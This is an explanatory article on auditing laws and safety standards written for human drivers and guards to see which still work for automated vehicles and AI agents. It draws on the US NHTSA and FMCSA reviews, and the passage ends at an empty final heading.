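# Auditing which rules written for people carry over to AI agents

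## What rules written for people assume, and what an audit looks for

A rule audit is a systematic reading of a body of rules to find which ones still work when a machine replaces the human the drafters had in mind. Officials tend to call it a gap analysis, a regulatory review or a scoping exercise. Since about 2009, regulators and scholars have run such audits on the rules for cars, trucks, drones and ships, and on parts of criminal and contract law. These audits are needed because laws, licences and safety standards seldom specify what sort of being they apply to. They refer to "the driver" or "the master", and everyone who drafted or enforced them knew that this meant a person who had hands, needed sleep and could lose a licence.

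Most law needs no audit, because, as the American law professors Crootof and Ard (2021) observe in *Structuring Techlaw*, existing law fits most new technologies most of the time. The inventor of a new device must still obey commercial law when selling it, and still commits a tort by hitting someone with it. Problems arise with rules that depend on facts about the person acting. The Australian legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) explains the general reason in *Recurring Dilemmas*: drafters work in a particular technological setting and make assumptions, explicit or not, about what is possible there. Traffic codes, for example, limit how fast a car may go but not how high, because cars do not fly.

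### A museum guard, and software in the guard's place

Suppose a museum has a rule, simpler than any real one, that a guard must be on duty every night. The guard must stay awake, remain on the premises, sign a log every hour and answer for any losses. The museum now wants to replace the guard with software that watches the cameras, locks the doors and calls the police.

The duty to keep a log carries over most easily, because the museum still wants an hourly record and the software can produce one. There is some minor doubt about what counts as a signature.

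The rule "Remain on the premises" needs reinterpreting when a program guards a museum. The cameras hang in the galleries, but the program may run on a server in another country, and any person backing it up may sit in a control room across town. Whether "the guard" is on the premises depends on why the museum wanted a guard there. If it wanted somebody who could reach any gallery within a minute, the distance to the control room matters a great deal, wherever the server is.

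"Answer for any losses" also needs reinterpreting, and this one is harder. A guard can lose wages or a job, or go to prison for helping with a theft. Software has no property to lose and no fear of punishment, so someone else has to bear the duty, perhaps the museum, the vendor or the firm whose employee ignored the alarm.

"Stay awake" becomes pointless when applied to a program. A program does not sleep, so the museum learns nothing from its compliance. The closest equivalents to dozing off are a frozen process or a dead camera, and the rule covers neither.

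That takes care of every written duty, but it misses what a human guard does without being told. A guard smells smoke, hears water dripping in the storeroom, helps the cleaner who has fallen off a ladder, and would probably balk if the director rang at two in the morning and asked for a painting to be loaded into a van. The museum never wrote any of this down because it came with having a person awake and in the building. When the guard goes, the museum loses all of it without breaking any part of the rule.

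### Addressees, assumptions and purposes

The addressee of a rule is the person or role that it binds. Here it is the guard, and elsewhere it may be a driver, a pilot, a ship's master or a buyer. Automation often divides the addressee's role among several parties instead of passing it to one successor. In the museum, the software watches, a remote operator (a person who controls or supervises from elsewhere) handles alarms, the vendor sends updates, and the museum decides when to switch the system on. Bennett Moses describes the same problem in family law. Before in vitro fertilisation, adoption aside, the woman who bore a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule giving custody to the "mother" didn't need to define the word. Afterwards, these could be two different women, and either could claim to be the "mother". Likewise, when one person did the whole job, the museum never had to decide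 which part of it made someone the guard.

A human assumption is a fact about people that a rule relies on. Some are explicit, or nearly so: a duty to stay awake assumes that guards sometimes fall asleep. Others are implicit. The museum's rule works only if a guard is in one place at a time, watches only one museum, can smell, and wants to keep the job. An auditor can find explicit assumptions by searching the text, but finding implicit ones takes imagination because the drafters may never have noticed them. For example, Land Line's *Report reveals regulatory barriers for commercial vehicle automated system*, an article in the trucking press, quotes a government review to the effect that the drafters of US trucking rules never considered a truck without a human driver on board.

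Auditors also have to separate a rule's wording from its purpose. An old teaching example in law is a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which Bennett Moses updates with two imaginary machines. A "bubble car" that is silent, clean and bounces harmlessly off people breaks the rule without conflicting with any of its purposes. A noisy, polluting "hover car" that flies above the park conflicts with those purposes but may not break the rule. The ban is over-inclusive for the bubble car and under-inclusive for the hover car. All rules are somewhat over- and under-inclusive, often on purpose, because a clear rule is easier to obey and enforce than one that fits its purpose exactly. New technology changes this trade-off after the rule has been drafted.

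Most rules also have more than one purpose, which makes this the most contestable part of any audit. Crootof and Ard use the example of a speed limit applied to a self-driving car. If the limit exists because people react too slowly at high speed, there is a case for exempting the car. If it exists to save fuel or reduce pollution, it applies to the car as much as to any other. The wording on the road sign is the same in both cases, so an auditor needs to know the rule's history and effects to choose between the two readings. Two competent auditors could classify the same provision differently without either misreading it.

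### What blocks the machine, and what disappears with the human

An audit can address two different questions. The first is which rules stop the machine. A barrier is a rule that an automated system cannot meet, or can meet only pointlessly, because the rule assumes a human. Regulators use the term themselves. In *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2018), NHTSA, the US car safety agency, asked the public which standards stood in the way of vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. In the museum, "remain on the premises" is a barrier if a "guard" must have a body. "Stay awake" is a milder barrier, because the system can meet it, but only pointlessly.

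An audit can also look for loopholes, meaning protections that disappear with the human because the rules took them for granted and never required them. Unlike a loophole in the everyday sense, this kind doesn't need anyone to exploit it. The idea comes from privacy law. Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) points out that society relies on "latent structural constraints", physical or technological limits that regulate conduct alongside the law. When technology removes such a limit, the protection ends even though the law hasn't changed. Crootof and Ard give the example of home-made guns. US federal gun control rests on regulating the sale and transfer of firearms, not their making, because making a working gun at home used to take so much money and skill that few people bothered. 3D printers exposed this gap by making guns easier to produce at home.

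Finding barriers and finding loopholes require different methods. To find barriers, an auditor reads the text and checks whether the machine can comply with each provision. This won't reveal the missing smoke alarm, because no provision mentions one. To find loopholes, the auditor has to start from the job, list what the human does in it, and check which of those things a rule ensures. This is slower and more speculative, and the list of what a guard does will never be complete.

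A lost protection probably also has fewer advocates than a barrier. A manufacturer that cannot sell its product has a strong reason to report a barrier, while the people whom a lost protection would have helped are scattered and mostly unaware of it. Crootof and Ard make the general point that the size, concentration and political power of the affected groups influence whether anyone corrects a regulator's early mistakes. So an audit that relies on public submissions is likely to receive more reports of barriers than of lost protections. If the museum ran such an audit, it might delete "awake" and "on the premises", conclude that the rule is ready for software, and make the building less safe.

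The answers to both questions also depend on the operating concept, a description of how the automated system will be used. The auditor tests each rule against this concept. Software that wakes a human guard dozing upstairs leaves the premises duty intact and keeps a human sense of smell in the building. Software with a remote operator keeps some human judgement but no sense of smell, and software alone keeps neither.

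### Four remedies, in order of effort

When an audit finds a problem, the usual remedies are to interpret the rule, grant an exemption, amend the rule or write a new one. Each tends to take more time and authority than the one before, and it is not always clear who should act. Crootof and Ard note that courts could extend speed limits to self-driving cars but lack a legislature's general power to make law, that legislatures lack an agency's expertise, and that an agency expert in road safety may know little about robotics.

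Interpretation changes how officials or judges read a rule without changing its text. The museum's board could announce that "guard" includes software. The U.S. Department of Transportation did much the same when it committed to reading "driver" and "operator" as not referring exclusively to humans. Courts also reinterpret rules. An old American exception to the hearsay rule admitted business records as evidence only if, among other conditions, the entry was the original or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly overwrite their records, and the print-outs used in court are made for the trial. Many courts, as Bennett Moses recounts, altered the rule to admit them. Reinterpretation takes little effort, but there are limits to how broadly a word can be read, and a convenient analogy can become settled doctrine unless someone keeps re-examining it. It also works much better on barriers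 than on loopholes, because calling the software a guard does not enable it to smell smoke.

An exemption releases a particular operator from a rule, normally for a limited time and on conditions, while the rule stays in force for everyone else. The museum might waive the premises duty for a year if the vendor installs smoke detectors and pays for a patrol that can arrive within five minutes. These conditions let an exemption close a loophole while it lifts a barrier. But each operator has to apply separately, which becomes a nuisance once the machines are common. Members of the US Congress have introduced bills to change the exemption requirements for automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

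To amend the text of the rule, the museum can add a duty made for machines, such as testing every camera once a minute, or switch to a goal-based rule, which states the result and leaves the means open. Such a rule might say that the museum shall detect any intruder within thirty seconds. The U.S. Department of Transportation has said it wants rules "as nonprescriptive and performance-based as possible". However, compliance with a goal-based rule can be harder to check. Guards and anyone who walks in on them know whether they are awake, but on a night without burglars, nobody knows whether the museum would have met the thirty-second goal.

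Functional equivalence is a middle course open to both interpreters and drafters. It treats a different means as compliant because it achieves the purpose of the rule. The best-known model is the electronic commerce law that UNCITRAL (1996), the United Nations commission on international trade law, drew up for countries to adopt. Many legal systems demanded "writing" or an "original", and both words assumed paper. The model law sets out what an electronic message must do to fulfil the purposes and functions of those requirements. The approach is stricter than it first looks when applied to the museum's log. The guard's hourly signature showed that a particular person was awake and attending at that hour, so a line that the program writes on a timer is not equivalent, because it shows only that the timer works. An equivalent entry would be one that the software can make only after it has checked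 every camera and door.

The last resort, which is sometimes necessary, is a new statute, treaty or code. In the nineteenth century American courts made railway workers bear the risk of injury, partly on the theory that the workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Air brakes and automatic couplers then made the companies better placed to prevent them, but the companies had little incentive to buy the equipment. Bennett Moses reports that only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress made safety equipment compulsory, and companies without it could no longer argue in their defence that workers had accepted the risk. But new rules can become outdated too. A 1992 US statute meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying was written with digital tapes in mind, and it missed the far larger volume of copying on the internet.

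*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses failures of this kind to argue against special legislation in general. It claims that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then "bespoke but brittle rules", and that the general-purpose tools of the common law would have served better. This is fairly persuasive for the duty to answer for losses, since ordinary negligence law can apply to a museum that trusts its collection to a faulty program. It is less helpful for the hourly signature, because general principles do not remove a specific written requirement. Negligence law also applies mostly after a painting has already been lost.

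### Beyond transport, and the levels of driving automation

The museum example applies to more than vehicles. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on the world with limited human direction. It can buy goods or move money under rules whose drafters pictured a person doing so. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) note in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that most laws assume human abilities and limits, and that an act that is harmless when a person does it may do damage at a machine's speed or scale.

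*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, gives auditors a scale of operating concepts for road vehicles. At Level 0 the human does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver keeps watching the road. Levels 3 to 5 use an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. At Level 3 a human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures, for instance by pulling over, so a passenger may sleep, but it works only within limits such as certain streets or weather. At Level 5 the system can drive in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could manage. As of March 2026, the Congressional Research Service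 found Level 3 in a few private models, Level 4 mainly in taxi and ride-hailing services in certain American cities, and no Level 5 vehicles in use.

A level applies to the feature running at the time, not to the car. The same vehicle can be at Level 4 on the motorway and Level 0 after the exit, so who or what a traffic rule addresses may change during a journey. SAE International's scheme defines technical roles by what the design expects of people, not by what they do, so a person who stops watching the road while a Level 1 cruise control is on remains the driver. The scheme expressly does not address legal questions about those roles, such as whether the law treats anyone in a Level 4 car as its driver.

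## The 2016 review of US car safety standards

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are the minimum requirements for new cars sold in the United States, and they cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, lamps and seat belts. NHTSA writes the standards but does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA runs its own tests to check them. Almost all of the standards were written before automated driving was a practical prospect. In its 2018 notice, NHTSA listed the assumptions about the driver behind many of them: the driver is a person, sits in the left front seat, and has to reach certain controls and see certain displays. A more basic assumption is that somebody is in the car, which may not be true of a delivery vehicle.

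In August 2015, NHTSA commissioned a rule audit from the Volpe Center, a research centre within the U.S. Department of Transportation that later also reviewed the trucking rules. The team published its results in March 2016.

### Two scans

The Volpe Center's *Review of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) for Automated Vehicles* describes two passes through the standards. In the first, the "driver reference scan", the team searched for explicit or implicit references to a human driver. The regulations define a driver as the occupant who sits "immediately behind the steering control system". Implicit references include controls worked by hand or foot and displays that a person must be able to see. The team reported finding such references in "numerous standards", but its summary gives no figure.

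The first scan produced only a list of rules that might cause difficulty, because a rule that mentions the driver's seat causes none in a car that still has one. To find out which rules mattered, the team devised 13 vehicle concepts for the second scan, from cars with limited automation to driverless designs, and tested the standards against them. The concepts differed in how far they departed from a conventional car, for instance by dropping the steering wheel, and in whether the vehicle was restricted to low speeds.

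In this second scan the team flagged 32 of the 63 standards, but only two of the 32 raised problems for automated cars of conventional design: Standard 135, on brakes, and Standard 114, on theft and rollaway. Standard 135 requires a foot control. Standard 114 requires a key in the starting system before an automatic gearbox can leave "park", and the team wondered whether a code sent from a smartphone counts as a key. NHTSA had long accepted a code sent by a wireless transponder, and found no explanation in the team's report of why a phone should be different.

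The remaining problems came from designs that removed the manual controls or rearranged the cabin. The standards apply to an automated car with a wheel, pedals and ordinary seats as they do to any other car. Without the wheel, nobody fits the definition of "driver", so it is unclear who should be able to see the warning lights. Some tests also become impossible to run, because the electronic stability control test in Standard 126 uses a machine that turns the steering wheel, and the stopping-distance test relies on a human driver who follows instructions. If seats slide or rotate, the existing crash tests and dummies may not measure how well they protect people.

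The figure of 32 is a count of possible barriers. The Volpe team aimed to be as inclusive as possible and described its findings as preliminary. NHTSA later sorted the barriers into tests that nobody can carry out on such a car and requirements that would serve little or no safety purpose in one. The second category could include a requirement for a light that warns of a fault when the passengers have no means of driving.

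### The letter to Google

While the Volpe team was at work, Google asked NHTSA much the same question about one car. The company wanted to build a vehicle with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, partly because it feared that passengers would try to override the driving system. In November 2015 it suggested three ways of reading the standards. NHTSA could treat "driver" as meaningless and the rules that mention a driver as inapplicable. It could read "driver" as the driving system. Or, in rules about the driver's position, it could read that position as the left front seat, whoever sat there.

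NHTSA (2016) replied on 4 February, after the Volpe team had finished its analysis but before the team published it. The agency decided that the driving system was the driver. It reasoned that no occupant could steer this car, so the driver had to be "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". This reading fits the definition poorly, since a computer is not an "occupant" seated behind anything, and NHTSA said it would consider amending the text.

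The new reading solved some problems. Standard 207 requires each vehicle to have a seat for the driver, which a computer doesn't need. Other provisions mention the driver only to specify a location, and for those NHTSA followed custom. Standard 110, for example, requires a tyre information placard on the "driver's side" pillar. Google could put it on the left, regardless of who was driving.

The reading failed where a standard specified a part of the human body. Under Standard 135, the main brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". NHTSA accepted that the system was the driver and noted Google's assurance that it would stop the car safely. But the system had no feet and the car had no pedal, and an interpretation may not contradict the plain words of a rule. The reading had similar problems with Standard 108, on lamps, which requires a headlamp switch that works by "a simple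 movement of the driver's hand or foot". It also requires turn signals that cancel themselves when the steering wheel turns back. Google's signals would cancel according to the position of the steering rack, the part that turns the wheels. NHTSA agreed that it would have intended this if cars without steering wheels had existed at the time. But this functional equivalence didn't help Google, because the same sentence also requires a manual control for cancelling the signal.

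NHTSA accepted the reading for many other provisions, but Google still could not certify its car. Standard 111 requires that the driver have a view of the road behind. NHTSA agreed that sensors could supply this view to the driving system, but the test measures what is visible from the driver's eye position, which the system does not have. In NHTSA's view, a manufacturer cannot validly certify compliance with a requirement the agency has no way to check. The same objection applied to warning lights that had to be "visible" to the driver, since Google's system would receive the information electronically. NHTSA could change whom a rule addressed by sending one letter, but it generally needed a rulemaking to create a new test, which is the formal process of proposing a rule, taking public comments and issuing a final text.

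The new reading would have opened at least one loophole. Standard 208 requires a seat-belt warning at the driver's seat. If the driver is software, that warning protects nobody, although a person may be sitting unbelted in any of the seats. NHTSA recommended an audible warning whenever an occupied seat had an unfastened belt, but it could not require one in a letter of interpretation. NHTSA also told Google several times that the company might wish to reconsider its view that nobody would ever need a pedal or other manual control.

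For most of the blocked provisions, NHTSA suggested that Google apply for an exemption, which would require evidence that the car was as safe as a compliant one. Google's project, by then called Waymo, dropped the car in 2017. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *A Primer on Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and AVs* (2017), Waymo switched to installing its system in other manufacturers' vehicles, which already met the standards. General Motors and the delivery-robot company Nuro asked for exemptions, and NHTSA published notice of both petitions in March 2019 (NHTSA, 2019).

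### Technical translation

The letter had shown that NHTSA could not solve the problem by interpreting its existing standards. In September 2017 the agency started a research project at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to draft alternative wording and tests, one standard at a time. *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Blanco, Chaka and colleagues, 2020), the first volume, covers 12 standards, six on avoiding crashes and six on protecting people in them. The researchers used a method they call technical translation, which modifies a requirement or test so that it demands the same engineering performance without depending on manual controls. The work covers only cars that have no manual controls and use a Level 4 or Level 5 system to drive every trip.

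The researchers went through each standard, its test procedures and any outside documents it incorporated. They coded each passage: 0 if they left it unchanged, 1 if the translation was straightforward, and 2 if further research might help. They kept the existing words where those worked. For example, one test in Standard 114 begins with an instruction to drive the vehicle down a 10 percent grade and stop it with the brakes. The Volpe team might have flagged this, but the sentence doesn't specify who drives, so it needed no translation. Elsewhere in the same standard, the researchers changed a requirement that the brake be "depressed" to a requirement that it be "activated".

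Blanco and colleagues drafted two definitions of "driver." In the first, the driver is either the person behind the manual controls or, when it is engaged, the automated driving system. In the second, only a person can be a driver, and each standard has to mention the system separately. The first definition follows the letter to Google, but drafters must write "human driver" wherever they mean a person. The second makes some passages wordier and others clearer. The researchers left the choice to NHTSA because they regarded it as a policy decision.

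Tests were harder to translate than definitions. The team modified a production car so that a computer could work its controls, and tried several ways of running a test on it. A person could send commands through a separate interface, engineers could program the whole sequence in advance, or the car could drive as it normally would. NHTSA could also rely on simulation or on the manufacturer's technical documents. Each method has drawbacks. The rollaway test requires operating the brake, the parking brake and the gears in an order that an automated system would probably never use, so testers may have to override its normal behaviour. The tyre-pressure test uses a particular public road course, which may lie outside the area where the system can drive. Technical documents describe what the designers intended, but they don't confirm that the finished car does it.

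The review also found that Standard 118 assumes a driver will be present to supervise the power windows, a role that has little to do with driving. The standard is meant to prevent the windows from trapping people, especially children. Windows comply if they reverse automatically when they meet an obstruction, or if they close only in certain circumstances when a driver is expected to be present, such as while the key is in the "on" position. After the engine stops, the windows may keep working until someone opens a front door, because that is how a driver leaves. In a driverless car, the responsible adult may be sitting in the back, or there may be no adult.

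One proposed translation would disable the windows when any door opens, and another would remove this exception for driverless cars. The industry and technical experts consulted disagreed about both. Some thought automatic reversal should be compulsory once everybody is a passenger. Others saw no barrier in the standard, or objected that the changes would make it stricter and more expensive to meet. This makes it difficult for the project to keep the level of safety unchanged. If NHTSA keeps the old wording, it can no longer rely on an adult to supervise the windows, so it has to demand more of the car to compensate. Blanco and colleagues disclose that most participants represented industry, not public interest groups, so the group's judgments about such trade-offs should be treated with caution.

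NHTSA released the fourth and final volume in December 2025. It covers 23 standards, including the brake and stability-control tests that had troubled Google. The documentation page of *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* still describes the volume as a draft from March 2023. NHTSA puts the project's total at 81 standards, but that figure is the sum of the four volumes and counts some standards more than once. For example, Standard 201, on impacts with a car's interior, appears in volume 1 and again in volume 4, where the researchers considered unconventional seating. NHTSA also asked the public, when it released the last volume, what had changed in the industry since the research began in 2017.

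### One standard, from flag to rule text

Standard 102 covers gear selection. It is meant to make shifting errors less likely, stop drivers from starting the engine in gear, and provide some extra braking at low speed. The Volpe team flagged its requirements for the order of the gear positions and for the interlock that prevents starting in gear.

Google's request concerned the gear display, which has to be "in view of the driver". NHTSA agreed that the driving system was the driver, but said it could not verify whether a display was in view of a computer.

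The Virginia Tech researchers went through the standard phrase by phrase. One provision begins "After the driver has activated the vehicle's propulsion system". They changed this to "After the vehicle's propulsion system has been activated", which works for a person or a computer. Another provision requires a neutral position between forward drive and reverse, so that a driver doesn't accidentally shift straight from one to the other. Among other options, they suggested that NHTSA could accept any other means of preventing an accidental shift, or limit the neutral rule to vehicles with human drivers. For the gear display, they suggested that the car might communicate the gear only to the driving system, or to nobody.

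Some experts consulted for the review wondered whether parts of the standard had any purpose in a car where no human could make a shifting error. That is a fair question about the neutral position, but less clearly so about the display, since a passenger about to step out might want to know whether the car is in "park". Standard 102 also contains no test procedure of its own, so NHTSA would need a way to check compliance even if the wording were perfect.

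### What has become law

NHTSA changed the crash-protection standards first, in a 2022 final rule. It had looked for concepts or terms in its standards that did not account for the vehicle designs it expected. The rule defines the driver's seat as one with immediate access to manual driving controls, which is very close to a definition the Virginia Tech team had drafted. A car without such controls therefore has no driver's seat, and its left front seat must meet the protection requirements for a passenger seat. The rule also exempts vehicles that never carry people from the requirements for protecting occupants.

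These standards were probably the easiest to adapt because they depend on where people sit and what they might hit. In a crash, a steering wheel affects what happens to someone in the left front seat, whether a person or a computer is driving. NHTSA could often apply its existing tests for the right front seat to the left one. A brake test that begins with a foot on a pedal has no comparable substitute.

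The standards on avoiding crashes have taken longer. In September 2025 the Department of Transportation announced plans to amend the standards on gear selection, windscreen wipers and defoggers, and lamps. The 2026 proposals concern gear displays, brake pedals, mirrors and identification lights. NHTSA had turned Google down on the first three in 2016. A standard does not change until the agency has considered public comments on the proposal and issued a final rule. Until then, the maker of a car with no brake pedal still needs an exemption.

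### The missing driving test

None of this work addresses whether an automated car drives well. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, a policy organisation, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, while the states have licensed drivers and overseen what happens on the road. NHTSA never had to test anyone's driving because state examiners did. If the driver becomes part of the car, federal standards cover the equipment around that driver but not how well it drives.

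The 2016 review was poorly suited to finding this loophole because the missing protection was in state laws on driver qualifications. The Volpe team did not examine those laws, according to the *US Safety Authority Report on Automated Driving* by CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers. NHTSA said plainly in its 2018 notice that the standards contain no provisions on a vehicle's self-driving capability, but it said this to reassure manufacturers that nothing in the standards prohibited automated driving.

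NHTSA can act against bad driving software. Manufacturers must keep their vehicles free of safety defects, and the agency can investigate and seek recalls. But like prosecution for traffic offences, this usually happens after something has gone wrong on a public road, whereas a licence test comes beforehand.

NHTSA is only now planning tests of driving competence, and they will be difficult to design. A brake standard can specify a speed and a stopping distance, but the Eno Center for Transportation argued in 2017 that a standard for the whole driving task might be impossible, because nobody can list every situation a car might meet and define the right response to each. NHTSA could start with particular skills, such as detecting and avoiding a dummy pedestrian on a test course, an example from its 2018 notice.

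The same notice points out that if the dummies always appear at the same places and times, a manufacturer could cheat by programming the car to stop at those points without using its sensors. A learner could memorise a test route too, but an examiner who sees her stop for one pedestrian can reasonably expect her to recognise the next one on a different street. NHTSA would have to vary the test enough to find out whether software can do the same.

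## The 2018 review of US trucking rules

Federal rules for commercial trucks and buses, unlike those for cars, cover the driver as well as the equipment. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations apply to companies that run these vehicles across state lines. They specify who may drive, for how long, how soon after drinking, and what to do when the truck breaks down. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) writes the regulations, and state agencies help enforce them. An auditor will find many more assumptions that the driver is human in these regulations than in rules about brakes and mirrors.

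The Volpe Center carried out this audit too, and published it in March 2018. In *Review of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations for Automated Commercial Vehicles*, Perlman, Bogard and colleagues (2018) looked mainly for rules that an automated truck could not follow or an inspector could not enforce. Their secondary task was to find gaps where the rules assumed a human.

### Four readers and thirteen trucks

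Four reviewers each read the full text of the regulations, then reread about half of it in more detail, so that two people examined every part closely. They worked from the text as of 10 October 2016 and later checked the amendments that two new rules made that December.

The reviewers flagged a passage if it required something on the road that an automated truck could not do or that an inspector could not confirm. They also flagged paperwork that the truck could not complete, and requirements that it could meet only at some cost and with no clear gain in safety. When they were unsure about a passage, they flagged it. The list is about 90 pages long, and Perlman and colleagues warn that not every entry is a real barrier. They do not report how often the two readers of a part disagreed, which would have been useful because the method relies so much on judgment.

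The review tested the rules against seven main operating concepts and six variations, mostly involving platoons, in which trucks follow one another closely under electronic control. Besides the driving, each description specified who inspected the equipment, who secured the load, who held a licence and how long the truck could keep going. The table below shows four of the nine issues in the review's summary table, for the seven main concepts. "Yes" means a potential problem.

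| Operating concept | Drivers' skills and licences | Hours of service | Inspection and cargo checks | Definition of "disabling damage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Drives itself on divided highways while the driver watches the road | No | No | No | No |
| B. Drives itself only at very low speed, in places such as ports | No | Yes | No | No |
| C. Drives itself on most roads, with a driver who takes over when asked | No | No | No | No |
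| D. Drives itself everywhere, with a licensed technician on board | Depends | Depends | No | No |
| E. As D, but the technician has no truck licence and the truck no manual controls | Depends | Depends | No | No |
| F. Nobody on board, with a remote supervisor watching constantly | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| G. Nobody on board, with a remote supervisor checking now and then | Depends | Depends | Yes | Yes |

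"Depends" means that the size of the problem depends on how FMCSA interprets a definition or a statement of whom a rule applies to. The reviewers knew what each truck did and what each rule required, but not which of several parties the rule would bind. The cargo column has no "Depends" entries because no interpretation of "driver" puts a person next to the load in concepts F and G.

The table is only a rough guide. Another row marks the duty to wear a seat belt in the driver's seat as a problem for every concept, but the review's own breakdown lists no problem for concept A in the part that contains this duty. The breakdown seems right, since concept A's driver has to stay at the wheel anyway.

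### Who counts as the driver

The regulations define a driver as "any person who operates any commercial motor vehicle", and a person as an individual, a corporation or other organised groups, so a company could be a driver. Software fits this definition less easily, despite NHTSA's letter to Google. Perlman and colleagues left the question to FMCSA, but worked out the consequences of several possible answers.

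If the software is the driver, it might well pass the practical part of the licence test, which includes backing up in a straight line. It is less clear how it would show the required knowledge. The medical rules make no sense for software, since they cover missing limbs and whether the driver can hear a "forced whispered voice" from five feet away.

If the driver is the technician on board, the technician can meet all these requirements but may have to learn skills the job never uses. The technician in concept E would need to know how to turn and change gear in a truck with no manual controls. Perlman and colleagues note that the industry is short of drivers and that automation could open the work to more people if the rules matched the new jobs. A remote supervisor has the same difficulty, and would also have to learn to inspect trucks and secure loads even though the job would never bring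 them near a truck.

### Fatigue

The hours-of-service rules limit how long a driver may drive and work before resting. For example, a separate rule for drivers who transport migrant workers generally allows ten hours of driving in any 24 before an eight-hour rest. These limits are a proxy for fatigue, which an inspector cannot easily measure at the roadside. A general rule also prohibits driving while too tired or ill to be safe, but a driver can deny being tired more easily than explain away an electronic log.

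The limits do little for safety if the driver is software, which does not tire. A driverless truck that obeyed them would stand idle for part of every day. Perlman and colleagues use the limits as their example of a rule that could cancel the benefits of automation without making anyone safer.

The general rule may be worth keeping, though. It applies when a driver's "ability or alertness" is impaired by "fatigue, illness, or any other cause", and a mud-covered sensor or a faulty update is arguably such a cause. If it kept the rule, FMCSA would need a way to tell when software was unfit to drive. Perlman and colleagues suggest research on how driving systems perform as their sensors wear out or get damaged, so that inspectors have something to check.

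If the driver is a remote supervisor, the limits make sense again, because supervisors get tired. Perlman and colleagues point out that air traffic controllers also have restricted schedules and drug tests. The wording is still awkward, because "driving time" means time spent "at the driving controls", and someone watching trucks on a screen may not be at the controls of any of them. The supervisor's shift would probably count as on-duty time, which includes any other work for the carrier (the company that runs the trucks). But a limit meant for a person steering one truck may not suit someone who watches four, as in concept F, or is responsible for ten, as in concept G.

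The technician is the hardest case. The truck in concept E has a bunk and can travel nearly 24 hours a day, so the technician may be asleep while it moves. The regulations count time in the bunk as rest, but if the technician is the driver, the truck would be moving while its driver slept. Perlman and colleagues found it unclear whether a technician who monitors the system is "at the driving controls". They also could not tell whether a technician asleep in a moving truck is performing a "safety-sensitive function", which determines when several of the drug and alcohol rules apply.

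Other rules also assume that the working day ends, but a truck that never needs to rest has no obvious end to its day. At the end of each day's work, drivers must report any defects they found in parts such as the brakes, tyres and lights, and the carrier must repair the dangerous ones before the truck goes out again. In the unmanned concepts, supervisors hand over to each other every eight hours while the truck keeps going. The reviewers flagged the reporting rule but did not discuss when the report would be due.

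### Presence

A truck driver must inspect the cargo within the first 50 miles of a trip and again every three hours or 150 miles. A technician on board can do this as drivers do now. With nobody on board, the truck cannot comply, whether the software or the remote supervisor counts as the driver. The software cannot get out and look, and the supervisor may be in another state. The company would have to station people along the route to do the inspections.

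Perlman and colleagues suggest that depot workers could inspect an unmanned truck before it leaves, or that sensors could allow remote inspection, although FMCSA would probably have to reinterpret or amend its rules to accept either. Neither would fully replace a driver. A depot worker sees the load before the trip can loosen it, and a camera can show a slack strap but cannot tighten it, while the regulations require straps that the driver can tighten during the trip. To be functionally equivalent to a truck with a driver, an unmanned truck that detected a loose load would also have to stop and wait for someone to fix it.

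Rules about paper forms are much easier to adapt. A driver who receives a form after a noise inspection must deliver it to the carrier at the next terminal, or mail it if the truck will not get there within 24 hours. Another rule requires some records to be "in the driver's own handwriting". An unmanned truck cannot follow these rules literally, but an electronic record would serve the same purpose.

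A truck carrying explosives, however, must have someone attending it at all times. That person must be on the vehicle, awake and out of the bunk, or within 100 feet with a clear view of it. Anyone who stands in for the driver must know the emergency procedures and be able to move the truck. A video link would provide the clear view but meet few of the other requirements.

Making a company the driver would solve some of these problems, since a company can keep records, pay fines and send employees to do inspections. Perlman and colleagues mention the developer of the driving system as a candidate, but say little about what would follow. The regulations often rely on the driver and the carrier to check each other. A carrier may not make an exhausted driver go out, and nobody may drive a truck until the driver is "satisfied" that its brakes and other parts work. If the developer also ran the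 trucks, it would hold both roles and be checking its own work. Owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, already hold both roles, but they have a strong reason to be careful about the brakes because they could be hurt if the brakes failed.

### No rule requires a human driver

For the secondary task, the reviewers looked for what they too called "loopholes". Their main example was that they found no provision explicitly requiring a truck to have a licensed human driver. The licensing rule, for instance, begins "No person shall operate a commercial motor vehicle unless" and then lists the tests that the person must pass. Read literally, it does not apply when no person is operating the truck.

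This helps developers, since a truck does not break the rules merely by being driverless, although duties such as the cargo check still imply that someone is there. It is less reassuring for other road users, because the licence, road test, medical examination and drug test can all cease to apply. Perlman and colleagues found that, unless FMCSA extends the driver rules to software, the regulations contain no specific requirement that an automated driving system drive safely.

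Perlman and colleagues also found several smaller gaps. Experienced drivers notice when the brakes are wearing and drive accordingly, but no rule requires software to do so. The rules include no qualifications designed for technicians or remote supervisors. Companies must pay a driver for every vehicle, which gives them a reason to put freight in one large truck. Without drivers, it may be cheaper to send several vans too light to fall under the regulations. Wages have helped keep freight under FMCSA's regulations, much like the practical limits that Surden describes in privacy law. They were unsure whether a shift to vans would be more dangerous.

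The review discusses gaps in four pages and describes its list as "far from a comprehensive" one. This is understandable because finding gaps was a secondary task, but it makes the review much better evidence about barriers than about loopholes.

### When a broken sensor counts as an accident

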